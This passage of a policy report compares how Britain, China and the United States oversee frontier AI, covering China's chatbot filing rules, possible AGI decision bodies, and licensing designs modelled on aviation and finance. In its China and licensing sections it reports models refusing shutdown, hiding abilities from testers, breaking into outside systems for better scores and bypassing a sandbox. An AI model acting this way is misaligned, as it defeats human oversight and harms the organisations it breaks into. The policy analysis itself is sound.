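Britain's main difficulty would be enforcement. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic could respond to a demanding law by releasing their best models later in Britain or not at all. A right of access limited to the few most capable models, with a short fixed testing period, would give them less reason to do so. The institute can already download models without permission once their developers publish the weights. For those models, the right would add little except that it could let the institute test them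 before publication, when the developer could still hold them back.

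## China: registration before release and several competing ministries

In China, a company must satisfy officials before it offers a chatbot to the public. No law in Britain, the United States or the European Union requires this. But Chinese officials mainly check what the chatbot will say, and rely largely on voluntary standards to address the risk that its model could attack computer networks or escape human control.

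### A chatbot's route to the public

China's main rules, the Interim Measures on generative AI services, cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A company in Beijing can therefore train a general-purpose model without a permit and use it internally indefinitely without filing anything under these rules. The duty to file applies to public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a vague test that in practice covers almost any public chatbot.

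The company starts with a security assessment, which it can do itself or give to a contractor. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out a method for this in 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and tries at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

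The method also applies to training data, and a company should not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get through the filing. According to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, China's first national standards in this field concentrate on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore pass all of these tests.

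The company then files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Beijing officials put the average filing time at two months. The process works more like a licence than a form submission, because the company cannot properly launch the chatbot until officials accept the filing.

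A second company that builds an app on the filed model follows a simpler process. It registers with the local office, and the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 services that had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions that had completed registration by 31 October 2026. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) puts the number of filed services at 64 in December 2023. The filing count includes services such as phone assistants and companion chatbots, so it gives little idea of how many frontier models China has.

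After the launch, the company must label the chatbot's output. Since September 2025, the rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people and hidden labels in file metadata. If the company finds that the chatbot has produced illegal content, it must stop that output, retrain or otherwise fix the model, and report it to the authorities. The Interim Measures contain no equivalent duty for a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test.

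Officials can inspect the service and require an explanation of its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation. They use these powers on a large scale. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first stage of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Much of the enforcement in 2026 concerned labelling rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jianying and Jimeng AI were among the apps penalised for labelling failures.

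According to a University of Cologne commentary, China's rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, also require a provider to carry out an assessment at launch, after a major technical change, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The rules cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Repeating the assessment is a good idea that could apply to frontier models too, since a model may become more dangerous when its developer gives it new tools.

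### Who else has a say

The CAC is the most powerful regulator of AI in China, partly because it is also the office of a Communist Party commission. But it shares the work with several ministries:

| Body | Main role |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Filings, content rules and inspections |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, telecoms and technical standards for industry |
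| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research programmes and research ethics |
| Ministry of Commerce | Exports of technology |
| TC260 | National standards for cybersecurity and AI safety |

Seven bodies, including the first five in the table, jointly issued the Interim Measures. If a criminal used a chatbot to write malware, the CAC could act against the service while the police investigated the criminal and the company's network security. The industry ministry might separately decide that its technical standards needed changing.

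Responsibilities overlap particularly in setting standards. TC260 writes national AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance, but in March 2026 the industry ministry consulted on 121 planned standards of its own. One covered the safe use of a common method for connecting models to outside tools, according to a headline in National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). A developer might therefore have to follow two sets of advice about the same AI agent.

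TC260 has tried to bring the institutions together in a new working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists vice-chairs from the public security ministry's research institute, the national computer emergency team and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

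Zhou's laboratory has published tests of frontier risks but cannot block another company's model. The CAC can block a chatbot, but its routine checks concern content. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the specialists to evaluate frontier models.

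The science ministry is involved much earlier, at the research stage. Ethics rules it issued with nine other bodies in 2023 require institutions to submit sensitive research to an ethics committee, and some AI models also need a second expert review. These reviews are among the few binding checks that can apply before a product exists. However, the committee usually belongs to the institution doing the research, so it is more like a company's internal safety team than a regulator.

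### What Chinese documents say about losing control

China's official documents are more explicit about frontier risk than its laws are. In September 2024 TC260, guided by the CAC, published a framework warning that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

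TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats the problem as more immediate. It finds that AI is already beginning to speed up its own improvement, and warns that the technology could advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The framework names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face.

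The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system to keep AI under human control, and for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. It does not oblige developers to do any of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but thought it might preview future standards and possibly regulations. Version 3.0 comes from the same committee and is also non-binding.

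TC260's method for grading risk could eventually matter more than the warnings. The 2025 framework set out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 was preparing a national standard for grading AI applications. If the CAC made filing requirements depend on the grade, a very capable model could face tests that an ordinary chatbot would not.

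The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but adds little for frontier developers. Its article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risk. The article gives developers no new duties, though officials could later use it as a basis for more detailed rules.

The most specific measure of 2026 is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May. The guidelines say that developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Chinese guidelines of this kind usually carry no penalties of their own, although The Straits Times describes these as requirements.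 Officials would need to turn them into regulations, or enforce them through the filing process, to give them the same force as the content rules.

A general AI law could do this. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up work on one, and in August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. But the government has been considering a law for years and has no binding deadline to finish it. Not everyone in the system sees loss of control as urgent, either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, though the summer's break-ins may have changed some minds.

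### Models that anyone can download

China's leading developers, including DeepSeek and Z.AI, publish the weights of many of their models. The filing rules apply to services, so a developer that publishes weights without running a chatbot may have nothing to file. Anyone who uses the weights to offer a public service in China has to file, but someone using them in Brazil does not.

TC260's framework acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing safety rules that a single company sets. This criticism is fair, and openness also has practical benefits. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after more restricted American models proved less useful.

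In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would ban the export of AI-driven methods for generating and altering malicious code, and would require a permit to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The public could comment until 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies.

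The registration form mainly covers who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it costs. This gives the government more information than it had before, but the form is a trade record rather than a safety evaluation. Technology that is already public is exempt.

The plan is also quite lenient toward new open releases. A ministry spokesman quoted in 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic permits, issued almost as soon as they applied. Running a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export, but offering it abroad through an app or programming interface would not. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state media account cited in ChinaTechNews'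 *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The distinction makes sense for controlling trade, since an online customer never receives the model itself, but it makes less sense for safety. A criminal abroad could misuse a hacking model through its programming interface, and an almost instant permit for publishing weights leaves little time to test them. The ministry could refuse automatic permits for the most dangerous models, but it has not published a capability test to identify them.

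### The association that represents China abroad

China has no government institute that tests frontier models as Britain's does. Instead, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes.

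CnAISDA brings together existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart and lets Chinese researchers discuss risks with them without waiting for the ministries to agree on who is in charge. But it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. China was also not among the founding members of the international network of safety institutes.

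In July 2025, a group of companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not take part. It adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

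### How strict the system is

China probably has the strictest pre-release rules for companies with a public chatbot. Officials can keep the product off the market until they are satisfied. The EU's AI Office can act against a model, but developers do not need its approval before release, and American developers can decline the White House's review. A Chinese developer would also find it hard to defy an informal instruction from the CAC, so the state has more power over companies than the written rules suggest.

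Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and strongly signal support for growth, and that this leniency could allow accidents or even disasters. Her claim about weak protection is harder to accept for content control after the campaigns of 2026, in which officials dealt with many products. Her warning about accidents still seems right for frontier models. A laboratory can train one, use it internally and connect it to the laboratory's own computers without passing any government test of whether the model can hack or deceive.

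Testing also suggests that companies are not closing this gap on their own. In May 2026 a report from Concordia AI's risk monitoring project found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An August update found that the project's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to summaries in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

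China could close part of the gap without a new law. The CAC already has a filing process, provincial offices and the power to suspend a service, so TC260 could add tests for hacking and deception to the standard that companies follow before they file. TC260's published priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents. It would be harder to find enough people in the provincial offices who could judge the results. The change would also not cover models that developers kept in-house.

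## Who would decide that AGI has arrived

No public authority is responsible for deciding whether an AI system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and none of the main AI laws in force imposes a duty that depends on that decision. The four bodies below come closest. Only the expert panel was supposed to rule on AGI itself, and OpenAI and Microsoft have probably abandoned the panel.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can decide | Who can challenge it |
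|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel in the OpenAI-Microsoft contract | Not announced | Whether OpenAI was right to declare AGI | Not announced |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Whether to halt a release or require safeguards | Two state attorneys general, if OpenAI breaks its commitments to them |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Who fills four of the seven board seats | A board committee and then employees, for one of the four seats |
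| Pentagon steering committee | Congress, which listed most members by office | Advice and policy for the Defense Department | Congress, through hearings or a new law |

### Definitions that give different dates

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. His co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower standard for "minimal AGI", which he defines as a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

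A developer might finish a system in 2027 that can do almost anything an ordinary office worker does at a computer, but has never produced an original scientific theory and needs a person to check any project that lasts more than a week. This system could well be AGI by Legg's standard but would clearly fall short of Hassabis's. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on whether "work" includes nursing and plumbing, and on whether a system that needs weekly checks is "highly autonomous". If robots took another ten years to learn plumbing, AGI could arrive a decade later under the charter than by Legg's standard.

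This disagreement matters more in law than in an interview or a forecast, because a legal duty has to start on a particular day. If a law required developers to stop training once they had built AGI, a company would need to know when it had reached that point, and a judge would need a way to check. Legislators would have to choose the test tasks, the passing score, the time and tools allowed, and whether to compare the system with average adults or specialists.

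Each choice could change the result. For example, a system might be able to do jobs that account for 60% of wages but employ only 40% of workers, so it would do "most" valuable work if measured by wages but not if measured by number of workers. Somebody would also have to run the test on models that developers keep in-house, which few regulators can demand to see.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

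For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to make this clause workable. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

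Profit is easier to check than intelligence, though the companies could still have argued about how much a system was able to earn. Profit is also a poor substitute for intelligence, because a brilliant system that OpenAI used only for its own research might never have qualified as AGI, while an unremarkable chatbot with enough subscribers could have.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Their announcement did not explain who would choose the panel or whether either company could appeal. A verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030. It would also have ended the companies' revenue sharing, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules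 Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. An independent panel was a sensible way to settle such a dispute, but its purpose was to protect the two companies' commercial interests. Nothing in the announced terms required OpenAI to tell a government about the system or delay its release.

OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived had not changed, but they amended the contract two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

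Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are very probably right about the payments and the product licence. But the announcement did not cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel may still have a small role in the unpublished contract. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes a revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it reports matches the April terms.

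This history should worry anyone who wants a law to depend on whether AGI has arrived. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions at stake tried a profit test and then a panel, and apparently abandoned both within about three years. This doesn't prove that experts couldn't recognise AGI, because the companies may have just wanted commercial certainty. But a developer facing fines or a forced shutdown would want certainty at least as much.

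### OpenAI's safety committee

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

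The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms a commitment that the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

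The committee can use these powers whether or not a model is AGI, which makes them much more useful. OpenAI also didn't have to settle whether GPT-6.1 Astra was AGI before holding it back in September 2026, a decision that CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes to worries about safety.

The nonprofit's independence is less convincing. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a criticism from Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but at the time of the reorganisation its own board consisted of those same directors plus Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one more director served only on the nonprofit's board.

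The two attorneys general can enforce the arrangement. Under the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI, the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it approves a change of control or a new mission for the company. It must also give notice before any material change to the safety committee's authority. Senior executives must be available for quarterly meetings, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

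Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of charities, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. But neither state's terms let an attorney general overrule the committee just because it approved a model that others considered too dangerous, and neither lets customers or the public appeal.

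California's memorandum mentions AGI without defining it or giving anyone the job of declaring that it has arrived. In its charter, however, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. The Delaware terms commit the company to using the charter's principles, so an attorney general might one day ask about this promise. OpenAI would still be the first to judge whether a rival was close enough, and it has an obvious interest in finding that none is.

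### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's board answers mainly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit at "key junctures" with effects far beyond the company. The arrival of AGI would presumably be one of those junctures, but the trust has no formal role in deciding whether it has arrived.

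*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would first elect one of five directors and gradually gain the power to elect a majority. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they have been able to elect four of seven since February 2026. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company prepared its November share sale. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and they choose their fellow trustees and successors.

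Their recent choices are well qualified but come from different fields. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. In October it added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put more pressure on the arrangement.

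The trust has little direct power over a model. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then press the directors they had elected to stop the transfer. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, but loops explains more clearly how it would do so. Before the share sale, loops also complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which may contain further rules.

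Ordinary investors have little say at Anthropic because its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, describes how this shields the company from investors who might want it to put profit first.

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the others. If it picks a director for that seat, or dismisses one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and let employees vote instead, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. That seat could decide the outcome if the board split four to three over a dangerous model, and employees with valuable shares might not vote impartially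 on who holds it.

An outsider who thought Anthropic had built AGI and was handling it recklessly would have less recourse than with OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic. Delaware law lets shareholders with large enough stakes sue directors who neglect the public benefit, but it does not give anyone the job of representing the public.

### The Pentagon's committee

Congress has mentioned AGI in at least one law, the annual defence act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of the other members are senior officers and officials, such as the vice chiefs of the armed services.

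U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) directs the committee to develop policy for systems more advanced than any in existence, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. The committee must also study how adversaries might use such systems and assess whether people could override them. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

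The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare points out, and building it triggers no legal duty. The committee cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. An earlier Senate bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but the final law used the broader name.

The Pentagon may not have taken the assignment very seriously. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had created the committee, though the law didn't require an announcement. Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues still think the committee could be valuable, because busy officials might otherwise not plan for AGI at all.

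The administration's use of "super intelligence" for all AI will make the report harder to write clearly. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. If the term already covers the Pentagon's existing software, the committee will need a different term for a machine that surpasses people.

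### Triggers that officials could measure

The main frontier AI laws avoid this problem by using other triggers, such as training compute, a company's revenue or the launch of a public chatbot. OpenAI's proposal for CAISI to test the most capable models would not require anyone to identify AGI either.

Specific dangerous capabilities are a better trigger than AGI for most safety rules. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in Britain's hacking tests gives a hospital or power company good reason to worry, even though it doesn't establish whether the model can do most human work. A law could require stronger security and a government test once a model reached a defined level of hacking ability, with separate levels for biological weapons and for evading human control.

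Any list of capabilities will be incomplete, because a model might have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Regulators would need the power to add new tests quickly and to act on other evidence, such as an incident during internal use.

Progress in using AI to improve AI should be measured separately because it affects how much time officials have to act. If a developer took a year to improve its models by a certain amount, then made a similar improvement in three months with the same staff and computing power, its research would be four times as fast, so a quarterly report to a regulator would cover as much progress as a yearly report had before. A law could require more frequent reports once the pace doubles and an outside inspection once it quadruples.

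The calculation would be harder in practice because developers keep hiring people and buying chips, and none will stop using AI for a year to provide a clean comparison. Developers also hold nearly all the data. Officials could combine estimates of speed with simpler facts, such as how many experiments AI designs and runs without help. A rough measure would be good enough to trigger an inspection, though probably not a fine.

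### Whether AGI needs institutions of its own

Capability tests don't cover some of the reasons people care about AGI. A system that could do most jobs might pass every safety test and still put millions of people out of work, or give one company or government far more power than its rivals. Product regulators and hacking tests would not address these problems. Countries would have to decide who could use the system, who would share in the profits and what they owed one another. These decisions can take years, so there is good reason to start before the technology exists, whether through national bodies or the proposed UN session on AGI.

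Others worry that a separate category for AGI would distract governments from existing models. Models did not have to be AGI to break into other organisations' computers in 2026. An agency that had to wait for AGI before acting could spend years arguing about the definition while such incidents continued, and each developer could insist that its latest model fell just short. AGI may also arrive gradually, with no obvious day on which new powers should begin. A new institution would also probably recruit scarce specialists from the few public bodies that can test today's models.

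For safety rules, the second argument is more convincing. An authority that can examine and delay a dangerous model today could do the same with AGI, and an expert panel's verdict would not give those powers to an authority that lacked them. But governments still need to prepare for AGI's effects on work and political power, and the Pentagon committee is a modest example of how to start without a formal trigger. A civilian body could publish a yearly assessment of how much human work the leading models can do, so that legislators could respond to changes as they happen.

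## Designs borrowed from medicines, finance and nuclear power

Most people who want a stronger overseer for frontier AI start from an existing one in another industry. By mid-July 2026 the heads of three leading laboratories had each published a plan, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the bodies they had chosen as models. Dario Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis preferred FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum similar to the UN's atomic energy agency. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about whether the government should have the final word.

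Two other designs have less famous backers. In one, government-licensed private evaluators compete for developers' business. In the other, a supervisor watches for dangers that build up across several laboratories, as central banks do across lenders.

### A licence to release a model, or to train one

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They would start with safety standards and a regulator that could punish developers for breaking them. Because punishment comes after a violation, they also considered requiring a licence for the most dangerous models.

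A deployment licence would work much like a medicine licence. A developer could not release a model widely until it had shown that the model met the safety standards, and the model would have to keep meeting them afterwards. A developer would also need a development licence before a training run. This licence might require the developer to assess the risks before training, protect the model from theft and keep a register of safety incidents.

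Anderljung and colleagues argued for starting this early because somebody could steal a model before its release, companies already use unreleased models internally, and some models never go on sale. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

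The 2023 proposal considered licensing justified only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and it warned that licensing the models of that time might be excessive. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate they supported licensing. OpenAI has since retreated from this position. Its 2026 blueprint would let CAISI recommend changes to a model but not block it.

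In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic used to support only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. After seeing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, he thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify going further. He would require outside tests of models above a compute threshold, covering four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it presented unacceptable risks in these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also cites aviation, medicines and nuclear power as precedents for evaluating the most powerful systems before release.

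The Anthropic bill that Politico published in October was considerably weaker than this, because the government would have had to persuade a court before blocking a model.

Another argument for licensing is that the US government already gives and withholds permission informally. Besides the June export order against Anthropic, officials persuaded OpenAI to make significant changes to its Sol model before release, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the interventions excessive. Under a licensing law, a developer would at least know what standard it had to meet, how long the review would take and where it could appeal.

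The most obvious objection to licensing is delay. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, by which time a frontier model would be long out of date. But a licensing agency can work to a deadline. Since 1992 Congress has let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide standard applications within ten months and priority ones within six. If it misses the date, the drug still has to wait. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if the testers missed their deadline. The FDA's approach is better because it puts pressure on the agency without letting companies benefit when it is slow, though an AI agency would need to decide within weeks.

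**Capture** means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues think this is more likely when officials know much less than the companies do. They suggest hiring independent experts, rotating staff and making officials wait before taking industry jobs. Licensing can also protect large firms from competition, because they already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated process. Limiting licensing to frontier models would spare most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with the leaders. The government could pay for that company's tests, which would cost little compared with the benefit of another competitor.

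**Unreliable tests** are a harder problem. Airliner designers must show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A licence might therefore reassure a hospital about a model whose dangers the testers had missed.

But tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into a well-defended network every time it tries, an agency has good reason to withhold a licence until the safeguards improve. The agency could also license a model for a few hundred customers first and allow wider use if nothing went wrong. A licence would then mean that testers had found no unacceptable danger so far, which is less than the public might assume but still useful.

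**Open models** raise the hardest objection, because an agency that revokes a licence cannot retrieve weights people have already downloaded. It would have to be more cautious about an open model than a closed one with the same abilities. It also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing an open model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

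He had a point, since strict American licensing could leave customers using foreign models that no American official had examined. Congress could apply the same rules to American cloud companies that host foreign models, which would cover most businesses but not a criminal with enough computers of their own. Licensing would therefore not permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading, but it might delay the spread, perhaps long enough for hospitals and power companies to repair their software.

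### What Boeing did on the FAA's behalf

The FAA's history shows how a licensing agency can fail. The agency does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's staff did much of the certification of the 737 MAX this way.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made it more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know this. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the model for 20 months.

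In 2019 a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to assess it independently. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft described the pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. Congress changed the law in December 2020 to give the FAA more control over who does this work and to forbid managers from interfering with it.

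An AI agency would be even more tempted to delegate, because the developers employ most of the specialists and own most of the computing power. It could reasonably let a company's staff check that the documentation is complete, but its own testers should examine anything new or anything that could cause a catastrophe.

The late change to MCAS also has a close parallel in AI. A developer can give an approved model new tools, or weaken a safeguard that annoys customers, making it a substantially different product. A licence would need to specify which changes require another review.

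In other respects the comparison makes AI look easier to oversee than it is. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners, investigators could recover the flight recorders, and airlines knew where every 737 MAX was. A new AI agency would have none of these advantages with an open model, and it might struggle to find out what a closed one had done.

### An industry body under a public regulator

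A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a public regulator. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, gets its money from stockbroking firms and can inspect, fine or expel them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and reviews its rules.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis adapts this design to AI. A standards body, funded mostly by the industry, would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as frontier, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The system would then in effect be licensing with a private examiner. The body could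 also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

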